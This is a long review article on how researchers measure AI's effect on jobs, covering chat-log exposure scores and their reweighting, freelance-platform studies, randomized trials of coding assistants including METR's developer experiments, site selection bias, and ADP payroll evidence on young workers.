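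The composite has a related problem, because dividing by ψ introduces a new distortion. In Massenkoff and McCrory's method, a task has to pass a threshold of use, and conversations beyond the threshold don't raise the score. The published score is therefore not proportional to ψ. For example, AI might cover half of the work in each of two occupations that each account for 1% of Claude's conversations, while one employs 2% of workers and the other 0.2%. Their values of ψ, the share of conversations divided by the share of workers, are 0.5 and 5, so their reweighted scores are 1.0 and 0.1. The larger occupation scores ten times as high, even though AI covers the same share of work in both and workers in the smaller one use Claude ten times as much per head.

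The ranking after reweighting fits this explanation. Statistical assistants fall 340 places, and the most exposed occupations become customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of which employ many people. Customer service already scored high in Anthropic's version, but it is hard to see why AI would affect a typical cashier more than a typical programmer. The reweighted composite also has a few extreme values. Its average across occupations is 0.006 and its maximum is 0.461, about 14 standard deviations above the average, so a few large occupations probably dominate the regression.

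A score that combines exposure with headcount helps show where the largest number of affected workers are, which matters for a national budget. A regression to test whether workers in more exposed jobs are more likely to lose them needs exposure per worker. The 93% cut therefore can't be read as the share of the original estimate caused by selection bias, because it may mostly reflect the switch to a different quantity.

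Another possible explanation for Copilot's smaller cut is how the scores are constructed. Tomlinson and colleagues' score also uses a threshold, so an activity's popularity hardly affects it. Two cases are too few to tell whether this explains the difference. The pattern also depends on the pandemic years. Without them, the composite has almost no effect left to remove, and Copilot's cut grows from 42% to 78%.

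### Projected job growth and the bounds

Yin and Ogut also replicate the relationship between the composite score and projected job growth. In their replication, a score one standard deviation higher is associated with projected growth over the decade that is 0.70 percentage points lower. Reweighting reduces this difference by 45%, to 0.38 points. The objections to the reweighted score apply here too.

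Using other sources changes the result much more. Copilot's score gives growth 1.50 points lower. Growth estimates based on consumer Claude shares range from 0.43 points higher with December 2024 data to 0.68 points lower with February 2026 data. ChatGPT data give growth 1.74 points higher, but the small margin of error on that estimate is misleading. The data have only five distinct values, one for each broad group of occupations, which the researchers spread across 1,112 detailed occupations.

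The most informative substitute is the Real-Time Population Survey, because it includes people who don't use AI. Projected growth is 1.67 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's workers who report using AI, the opposite of Anthropic's result. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because educated professionals use AI more and forecasters may expect their occupations to grow for other reasons. Even with better coverage of the workforce, a correlation with forecast growth doesn't measure AI's effect on employment. The survey estimate also uses only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents.

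Yin and Ogut can't observe true exposure, so they use partial identification, which means reporting the range of values that the data allow instead of a single corrected number. The original and reweighted estimates are the ends of that range. They conclude that one standard deviation more exposure goes with projected growth that is 0.38 to 0.70 points lower and with a fall in employment since 2022 of 0.01 to 0.14 points.

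Reweighting corrects for which occupations appear in the log, but not for which tasks people in those occupations bring to the chatbot. The range contains the true value only if these two selection effects bias the estimate in the same direction, which Yin and Ogut call the maintained ordering condition. They find it plausible because early users probably pick the most rewarding tasks, but they acknowledge that nobody can check it with current data.

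Even if it holds, it doesn't seem to justify the range. Suppose employment truly fell by 0.20 points, and the mix of occupations adds 0.10 to the estimated fall and the mix of tasks adds another 0.05. The original estimate is then 0.35. Reweighting removes the 0.10 and leaves 0.25, so the true fall is smaller than both estimates. For the truth to lie between them, the two biases would have to have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, the reweighted estimate is at best a limit on one side.

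The error model also conflicts with the paper's discussion of reweighting. According to the appendix, over-representing exposed occupations generally makes the estimated effect too small, but the discussion treats the original estimate as too large. Standardising the scores cancels the stretching that λ describes, leaving the true effect of a standard deviation of exposure multiplied by the correlation between the score and true exposure. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a faulty score could still only shrink the effect. On those assumptions, apart from sampling error, the true fall in employment would be at least as large as the biggest estimate, 0.222 points, which is outside the reported range.

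A score could still exaggerate the effect if it also reflected something else that reduced employment. For instance, technology companies cut many jobs after 2022 as interest rates rose, and an estimate based on a score dominated by programmers might count those losses as part of AI's effect. This concern is reasonable, especially given the failed checks on earlier trends, but the model excludes it by assuming that a score's errors are unrelated to other influences on employment.

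The paper's results table gives another set of bounds, from 0.38 to 1.74, although the text explains why the results from other platforms shouldn't form a range of this kind. The table also omits the signs, though 0.38 is a reduction in projected growth and 1.74 is an increase.

### A retraining fund

Policymakers may use exposure scores to decide who needs help. Yin and Ogut illustrate the risk of doing so with a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. If the fund is divided according to consumer Claude conversations, about $3.9 billion goes to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have a bachelor's degree. If it is divided according to employment, more goes to sales, transport, production and food preparation.

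Based on the shares in the earlier table, computing occupations would receive about $3.2 billion under the conversation rule and $340 million under the employment rule. Food preparation would receive $70 million under the conversation rule and $880 million under the employment rule.

The simulation is a good warning against allocating money by chat volume. But it doesn't compare two measures of exposure, although the paper's introduction suggests it does, because the employment rule uses no information about AI. That rule would give a large occupation the same amount even if AI could do none of its work. The $3.9 billion also isn't the amount that changes hands, because the employment rule gives some money to well-paid graduates.

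Yin and Ogut give a broader reason to expect that chat-based scores will miss vulnerable workers. They compared how 15 characteristics of occupations are associated with Claude use and with employment. Claude use was more closely associated than employment with high wages and degrees, and less with smoking, short sleep and severe distress. Five of the differences were statistically significant on their own, but none remained so after a standard correction for testing 15 at once. The differences are still in the direction one would expect from a log with so few cooks, cleaners and drivers.

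### What economists can still learn from logs

Neither Anthropic nor other economists seem to have published a detailed response to Yin and Ogut, and the practice they criticise continues. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to estimate effects on wages and employment across 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, points out that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects, and urges care in using them for policy.

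The score also depends on choices made in analyzing a single company's data. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic weighted each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job, which changed its estimate of which jobs are exposed.

Yin and Ogut recommend that researchers try several platforms, report a reweighted estimate next to the original, and distinguish what AI could do, how many workers use it, and what those workers use it for. Trying several platforms takes little effort and would show which results depend most on the choice of platform. Reweighting is useful only if it produces a figure per worker, which theirs generally doesn't.

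Separating the three quantities is the most valuable suggestion, because logs can measure only the last of them, and adoption rates have to come from surveys. Bick and colleagues found that workers tend to have a lot of autonomy where adoption is high despite low predicted exposure, and neither capability ratings nor chat logs measure autonomy. A score could combine an occupation's adoption rate from surveys with the tasks its users bring, as recorded in logs, although surveys still have too few respondents in many occupations for this to work well.

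Logs are also better evidence of what AI can help with than of what it can't. If thousands of people use Claude to reconcile accounts, AI is useful for at least some of that work, whoever those people are. If nobody uses it to plan a restaurant's shifts, the reason may be that AI does it badly, that restaurant managers use another product, or that they haven't tried. Logs can therefore support a minimum estimate of how much of a job AI can help with, but a score of zero doesn't show that a job is safe.

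## Evidence from online freelance platforms

Online freelance platforms come closer than conversation logs to showing whether people lose work to AI, because they record clients hiring people for specific tasks. Upwork, one of the largest, matches clients with freelancers around the world who write, design, program, translate or do bookkeeping, usually on short-term jobs.

Economists turned to these platforms first because clients there can react to a new technology within weeks. A company that wants fewer staff copywriters has to lay some off or wait for them to leave, whereas a client can stop posting jobs. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the economist Xiang Hui said in WashU Olin's *Study: AI tools cause a decline in freelance work* (2023). Contracts are also dated and freelancers' work histories are public, so researchers could compare the months before and after ChatGPT's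 release on 30 November 2022.

### The first studies

Three teams compared work that ChatGPT could do with work it was less able to do. For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers. For *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job posts on a large platform. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* puts the number of posts at 1.4 million.

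In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 groups of similar skills. With help from GPT-4o, they labelled 45 groups unaffected and 12 substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as a freelancer. In the other 59, the work still needed an expert, but a model could at least halve the time it took.

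| Study | Period | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022 to April 2023 | Writers and editors with freelancers in less affected occupations | 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings per freelancer |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing and coding with manual-intensive work | 21% fewer posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 to September 2023 | Substitutable with unaffected skills | 24% fewer posts |

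The 2% is much smaller than the other two results, but much of the difference comes from the units. Hui and colleagues measured jobs on a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros. A change of 0.02 on that scale means 2% only if most counts are well above zero, and these freelancers started a job in only 18% of months. In the paper's more detailed estimates, a writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, and writers who did get work took about 5% fewer jobs. Together these imply that the number of jobs per writer fell by more than a tenth.

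The 24% fall is relative to posts for unaffected skills, which rose by 17% after the launch. Teutloff and colleagues report that posts for substitutable skills fell by 7%, but they got that figure by adding the two percentages. The changes multiply (0.76 × 1.17 = 0.89), so the fall was about 11%. More than half of the measured gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. That part of the gap is an effect of AI only if posts for writing and translation would otherwise have grown just as fast.

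Changes in demand varied widely by skill. Relative to unaffected work, job posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59% and posts for translating Western European languages fell by 23%, while posts for building chatbots nearly tripled. The fall in posts for substitutable work was statistically significant only for jobs of up to three weeks.

Image generators offer a useful check because they came out several months before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues found that designers and illustrators lost almost exactly as much work after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released in 2022 as writers later did. Demirci and colleagues' 2024 working paper found 17% fewer job posts for image creation. A slump that hit writers in late 2022 would not explain these declines in image work.

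### What the 2026 studies add

The early studies all end by September 2023, long before AI agents could carry out large projects. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, which has the longest record so far, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each freelancer's job category for exposure, using the same task ratings that Anthropic's exposure score starts from. Contracts in the most exposed category, translation, fell by an estimated 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. The average freelancer's exposure was about a third of a translator's, so the implied loss for a typical freelancer is much smaller.

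These percentages probably also understate the fall, because the researchers used a similar scale and more than half of their quarterly counts are zero. If contracts fell by the same percentage for everyone, the 7.0% would correspond to a true fall of at least 14%.

Siddiq and Zhang also found that in categories exposed to AI, price became a better predictor of who got hired, while experience, credentials and reviews became worse predictors. This fits a suggestive result from Hui and colleagues that highly rated freelancers lost at least as much work as others.

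OpenAI and Upwork reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). Their researchers compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, and found no simple pattern of substitution. ChatGPT use was more often for writing and advice, while Upwork posts were more often for technical implementation and visual production. The researchers consider this consistent with businesses still hiring freelancers for work that someone has to build and deliver. But the same pattern would appear if clients had already moved their writing to ChatGPT and left the rest on Upwork. AI-related posts also offered fixed budgets about 52% larger than other posts in the same subcategory and month, though these figures measure what clients offered rather than what they paid. Both companies also benefit commercially if readers conclude that freelancers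 do well alongside AI.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used firms' payments through Ramp to study the clients of freelance marketplaces. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the spring of 2022 paid none three years later.

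Some of this fall would have happened without AI. The sample includes only firms that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, so it includes firms that needed a single project but none that started buying later. Stevens also found that the firms that relied most on marketplaces in the spring of 2022 cut back most, but firms tend to spend less after an unusually heavy quarter anyway. The heaviest users had also spent significantly more in late 2021, which Stevens acknowledges may mean their spending was already falling before ChatGPT.

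Among those heaviest users, each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with only 3 cents more spent on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group. Stevens interprets the difference between the drop in freelancer spending and the rise in AI spending as a cost saving, which is right only if AI did the work the freelancers used to do. Firms might instead have dropped the work or given it to their own staff, whose time does not appear in the payments.

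There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp payments to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 American firms. Over the two years after adoption, the firms that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff than comparable firms that later became heavy spenders but had not yet adopted it. Lighter users showed no detectable change. AI may not have caused the growth, because adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. Still, a firm that stops paying freelancers is not necessarily employing fewer people.

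### Why employees may fare differently

Hui and colleagues warn that the size of their estimates may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Most differences between freelancers and employees suggest that the effect is larger on freelance platforms than in ordinary jobs.

Freelancers usually deliver a file, such as a translated contract or a logo, and a chatbot can produce the same kind of file. An employed copywriter also attends meetings, deals with clients and knows why the last campaign failed. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and co-authors argue that AI could automate some of an employee's tasks without being able to replace the whole worker. This makes AI's effect on freelancers larger than its effect on employees, although the difference should shrink as AI agents take on longer and more varied work.

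Ramp's *AI's first substitution* also points out that companies can let freelancers' contracts expire without severance pay or an HR process. This makes the effect on freelance platforms larger at first. Employers may eventually make similar cuts by leaving vacancies unfilled, in which case the effects on freelancers and employees would differ mainly in timing.

People who hire through a website are probably quicker than most employers to try new software, which would also make the platform effect larger for now. There is little evidence for this, because the studies of freelancers and job posts do not record whether clients use AI. Stevens observes clients' AI spending, but only for customers of Ramp, who pay for AI far more often than American firms in general.

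The location of freelancers could instead make the platform effect smaller, because a client saves less by replacing a cheap freelancer abroad than an American employee. Only 16% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' main sample were in the United States. However, Teutloff and colleagues report that freelancers in high-wage countries typically do the substitutable work, so the difference in savings may be modest. AI can also help freelancers in poorer countries while reducing demand for their work, and platform data show only the net result. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, calls this combination the "adoption bind".

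Finally, the platforms are tiny. Siddiq and Zhang found 201,857 searchable Upwork profiles in March 2026. If 16% belonged to Americans, that would be about 32,000 people, or one in every 5,000 American workers. Some freelancers have no searchable profile and others use different sites, but even ten times as many would be a very small part of the workforce. A market this small can lose work without total employment falling, as when a marketing assistant uses ChatGPT to write a blog post that a freelancer used to write. This again makes the effect on platforms larger than the effect on employment as a whole.

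### Freelancers who switch fields

All these studies except the one by OpenAI and Upwork rely on a comparison group, which is connected to the group being studied because both work on the same platform. AI can affect the comparison group directly. Hui and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because they compared writers with people who do data entry and administrative work, among others, and chatbots can help with those jobs too.

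Freelancers can also move between the exposed and comparison groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that freelancers moved from exposed fields into programming, where demand was also falling. If displaced writers bid for web design jobs, each web designer wins fewer jobs. A study that follows individual freelancers would then underestimate the harm to writers, because the web designers it compares them with are losing work too. Counting job posts largely avoids this problem, because extra bidders don't change the number of posts.

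Post counts are more easily distorted when clients shift spending between types of work. Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs and 100 design jobs a week, then use ChatGPT for ten of the writing jobs and spend the savings on ten more design jobs. Writing posts fall by 10% but end up 18% below design posts. Some of the 17% growth in Teutloff and colleagues' comparison group could have come from such shifts.

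Both Upwork studies of individual freelancers also took each person's occupation from a single snapshot, one in April 2023 and the other in March 2026. A writer who had become a chatbot developer by the snapshot date counts as a developer even for earlier writing jobs. Siddiq and Zhang think that few people switch and that any switching into less exposed work would make their estimate too small. But if the switchers were the most adaptable writers and found plenty of new work, they would raise demand in the comparison group and make the estimate too large.

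### Freelancers who leave

The snapshots also omit anyone who had closed their account. Suppose 10 of 100 writers lose all their work and close their accounts, while the other 90 carry on as before. The total amount of writing work has fallen by 10%, but the data show no change.

Freelancers who leave a platform are unlikely to be typical. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study of a design platform where, after image generators arrived, less skilled designers left and more skilled ones moved to more complex work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites another study in which falling demand led some freelancers to withdraw. If weaker freelancers are more likely to leave, that could help explain why highly rated freelancers seem to have suffered most. If the weaker writers who lost the most work had already closed their accounts, the weaker writers still in the data would be the ones who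 coped.

Freelancers who stop working but keep their accounts open cause the opposite problem. Siddiq and Zhang record them as having zero contracts, so a translator who took a well-paid salaried job in 2024 looks the same as one who can't find a client. Researchers would need records that follow people off the platform, such as tax files, to distinguish the two.

The same study covers only people who had a contract in 2022. This leaves out three-quarters of the profiles, including everyone who joined later. If a client replaces an established translator with a newcomer, the study counts the lost contract but not the new one. The estimate therefore describes freelancers who were established before ChatGPT's release, and the platform as a whole may have done better or worse.

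### Platforms as an early warning

Despite these problems, platforms may be an early sign of what will happen to employees. The losses began within months of each product's release, were largest in work that the models did well, and were still growing in early 2026. If employers are responding to the same tools more slowly, platform data could give governments and workers some time to prepare.

For that to be true, the tasks that disappeared from the platforms would have to take up a large part of employees' paid time, and employers would have to respond by cutting jobs rather than giving the same people other work. Most of the lost freelance work must also have gone to AI rather than to the clients' own staff. Employment growth at firms that spend heavily on AI casts doubt on this last condition.

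A fall in freelance spending is an early sign of AI's effect on employment only if AI caused it. Freelancers are among the easiest costs to cut in a lean year, so spending on them can also fall before a general downturn, or when no downturn follows. The pattern across occupations is more informative than the total. If platforms do give early warning, the occupations that lost the most freelance work should later lose the most employees, with translators and copywriters affected well before accountants.

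## Experiments with software developers and other computer workers

Demand for some kinds of work fell on freelance platforms after AI tools appeared, but the platforms' data can't fully separate AI's effect from that of other changes. An experiment can do this by removing selection into use. If a company randomly assigns an AI assistant to some of its programmers, those with and without it should be alike on average in skill and enthusiasm, because the programmers don't decide who gets it. A later gap in output that is too large to be chance is then an effect of the assistant.

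Random assignment does not correct for how participants were selected. A trial of AI at a software company measures the effect on that company's programmers, and people elsewhere may respond differently. How well the result applies to them depends on why the company ran the trial and which of its workers and tasks were included.

### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as a developer typed. The manufacturer invited everybody, in random order, over about six weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code,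 and colleagues usually review it before accepting it.

| Company | Developers | Trial dates | Extra pull requests, using the lottery | 95% interval | Extra pull requests, comparing users with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% | 2% to 53% | 8% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 18% | −19% to 55% | 53% |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | 54% | −30% to 138% | 2% |
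| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% | 6% to 46% | 6% |

People usually quote the combined gain of 26%, but its confidence interval is wide, and Microsoft is the only one of the three companies with an estimate clearly above zero.

The lottery estimates are also averages for developers who used Copilot because their company offered it. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with an offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer raised average use by only about 18 percentage points over those weeks. If the offer affected output only through use, the gain per user was 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%. The 27% in the table comes from applying the same reasoning to a longer period, with more weight on the weeks when use differed most between the groups. Cui and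 colleagues point out that the developers persuaded by an emailed offer may be those with the most to gain, or less active ones with little to gain.

The last column gives the difference-in-differences estimates that the researchers would have reached without the lottery, by comparing developers who had started using Copilot with those who had not. This method gives a much smaller gain than the lottery at Microsoft and a much larger one at Accenture. The lottery estimates are too imprecise to prove that the simpler ones are wrong, but since the two methods differ in opposite directions at the two companies, it isn't safe to assume that comparing users with non-users always exaggerates AI's benefits.

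Keeping a group without AI was already difficult in 2023. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers randomly assigned to the control group began asking for Copilot. A second trial at Accenture collapsed when the company laid off 42% of its participants. That trial gave a rough estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests, with a margin of error of about 70 percentage points. Including this estimate lowers the combined gain to 21%.

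Newer staff seemed to benefit more. At Microsoft, developers with below-median time at the company completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for longer-serving developers, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

These trials tested a tool that completed lines of code, but developers now hand whole tasks to agents. The closest update, also from Microsoft, did not assign tools at random. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimated that engineers who took up either agent merged 24% more pull requests over the next 16 weeks than they otherwise would have. This is similar to the earlier figure, but these engineers already had the older Copilot, so the 24% is in addition to any effect of that tool.

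The estimate also covers only engineers who used an agent in the first week of the rollout and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period beforehand. It compares these keen users with colleagues who never used either agent. When the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no gap between the groups, which suggests that adopters were not already pulling ahead. But engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. A team with a big launch that spring could therefore have adopted agents together and merged more code because of the launch. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped the study.

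Pull requests can increase without an increase in finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding sped up, but output and employment changed less than the coding gains implied. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision.

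### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business software company and its contractors. An assistant built on an OpenAI model read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the best workers gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

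The company introduced the assistant in stages, without random assignment, and the researchers compared workers who already had it with those who did not yet. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the assistant. Cui and colleagues cite the lack of random assignment as a drawback of such studies.

The study is good evidence that an AI assistant can help new staff catch up, but much weaker evidence about call centres where AI handles the whole conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they had no data on wages or on the company's overall demand for labour, and that companies might eventually build systems that replace these workers.

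### The 2025 trial with open-source developers

The best-known experiment to find that AI slowed people down was much smaller. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR, who had an average of five years' experience on the mature open-source (publicly available code) projects they worked on. The experiment randomized tasks instead of people, with a random draw deciding whether developers could use AI on each of the 246 tasks they completed. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

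Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, so a survey of these 16 people would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The slowdown conflicts less with the other results than it appears to. These developers knew their code very well, and in the Copilot and customer-support studies the most experienced people gained least. METR also measured a different outcome, timing individual tasks, while Cui and colleagues counted how many tasks a developer finished in a week. The trial provides no evidence that a newcomer to one of these projects would have slowed down. METR no longer treats the 19% slowdown as a guide to the effect of current tools.

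### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks. As before, they described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, then recorded how long the work took.

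The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these estimates show small or uncertain gains from tools that many programmers had come to depend on. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment.

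Some developers refused to join METR's experiment. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

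Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to two hours. All ten tasks take 100 hours by hand and 8 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 76 hours with AI, so AI saves 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI saves the most time out of the experiment, the remaining eight take 80 hours by hand and 72 with AI, and the measured saving is 10%.

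Now suppose the tools improve, and AI can do four of the ten tasks in two hours each. The true saving rises to 38%. If the developer withholds all four from the experiment, the measured saving is still 10%. An experiment of this kind can therefore miss most of the progress in AI.

The random draw can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before it takes place. After the draw, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the average time without AI came out too short, which would again make AI look less useful.

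The size of the bias depends on whether developers know which tasks AI speeds up. They withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt such expectations. If their guesses were no better than chance, withholding tasks would hardly change the estimate. METR also thinks that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent re-analysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions about the missing data that deliberately favour AI. That is well above the estimate for the new recruits, but far below the tenfold gains that some tasks seem to offer.

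The direction of any bias from other problems is less obvious. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier for developers to refuse, although METR thinks the main cause of refusals was higher expectations of AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Some chose different kinds of work when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the time saved may not match the value gained. METR's May 2026 survey asked about speed and value separately (METR, 2026).

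METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. Randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But it would also drive away even more of the most enthusiastic AI users, since half the participants would have to give up AI entirely.

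Experiments can also compare AI models instead of asking some participants to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned each participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the full eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because METR set the task, participants could not withhold it.

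However, the pilot answers a narrower question, because it compares only two models on one job. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that experiments with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. METR's preliminary analysis of Claude Code logs also points to larger gains from newer models. It doesn't require recruiting participants, but it relies on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand.

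### Which companies run experiments

The refusals in METR's study probably make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, while the choice of companies may make it look larger. Site selection bias arises when the places that run a trial differ from those that don't in how much the programme helps them. It can distort estimates of the programme's overall effect even if every trial is flawless.

Allcott (2015) measured this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using 111 randomised trials of one programme. Opower, a company that worked with American electricity utilities, sent households information that encouraged them to save energy, and the trials covered 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the savings at the next 101 sites. The predictions were substantially too high.

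The ten trials all took place where the programme worked unusually well, for several reasons. Utilities in areas with more environmentalists were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the average saving fell as they extended the programme to others. Ten successes in a row were therefore weaker confirmation than they would normally seem. Allcott concluded that predictions for new places can stay biased even after many replications.

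The AI trials cover far fewer sites and raise similar concerns. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. The three companies in the Copilot study ran their trials to decide whether to adopt the tool, so they were already interested in it. They also agreed to share their data, which a company with a disappointing trial may be less willing to do.

Companies also need an easy way to measure output. All three used GitHub, which tracks every pull request, and the support company had a record of every chat. Work recorded this way often consists of text or code, which is where language models are strongest. A hotel testing AI with its cleaners would first have to decide what to count. For these reasons, the gains at the companies in these trials are probably larger than an average employer would see from the same tools.

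### What it takes to apply a result elsewhere

Researchers can estimate the average effect on a new group if they know the effect on each type of worker in that group, and if the people they studied are typical of their type. They multiply each type's effect by its share of the group and add up the products.

The Microsoft estimates, though imprecise, illustrate how the average gain depends on the mix of developers. They put the gain at 39% for newer developers and 13% for longer-serving ones, so a team split evenly between the two would gain 26%. At a bank where only a fifth of the developers are new, the gain would be 0.2 × 39 + 0.8 × 13, or about 18%.

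The second part of the condition is harder to meet. Allcott had rich data on the households in the first ten trials, but the predictions still failed. A World Bank blog post on the study notes that a site may succeed because of something like close social networks, and that measuring every trait that matters is notoriously difficult. For AI, such a trait might be a manager who gives people time to experiment, so two banks with identical staff on paper could get different results.

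Reweighting fails if the new group includes a type of worker that no trial has studied. If a third of a company's staff are drivers and no trial included drivers, the data contain no drivers to give more weight to, so the effect on the whole staff can't be calculated.

The experiments above leave out a great deal of work, because every participant worked at a computer. The earlier experiments that Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider closest to theirs involved programming, professional writing, a law school exam and management consulting. None of them randomized people who work mainly with their hands. Experiments in Kenya and Nigeria, though, have reached people outside the large companies that hosted these trials.

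The closest thing to offline evidence in that discussion is a study of taxi drivers who used a non-generative AI tool that suggested routes where they were likely to find customers. The tool cut their search time by 5%, and the least skilled drivers saved the most time. This resembles the pattern in customer support, but the study covers only one tool in one occupation.

Anyone who applies these gains to a whole economy is therefore guessing about most manual workers. Suppose 40% of workers have jobs like the ones in the trials and gain 15%, and the gain for the other 60% could be anywhere from nothing to 15%. The average gain would then be between 6% and 15%, and further experiments with programmers would not narrow that range.

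## Payrolls, job adverts and national employment registers

Employment records can show whether employers are still offering a job, whereas experiments measure how AI affects people who already have it. The records also include workers who have never used a chatbot. Private records are detailed and available within weeks, while the best public ones cover nearly everybody but come out later. Studies of these records have produced conflicting results on whether work has declined in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, especially for people in their early twenties.

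### Young workers in ADP's records

ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million Americans, about one worker in six. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to track monthly employment up to June 2026. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI with the same capability ratings that Anthropic's exposure score starts from, then sorted occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

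Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, which include software developers and customer service workers. It rose by 10% in the other three groups. Young employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs became no more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Base pay hardly changed.

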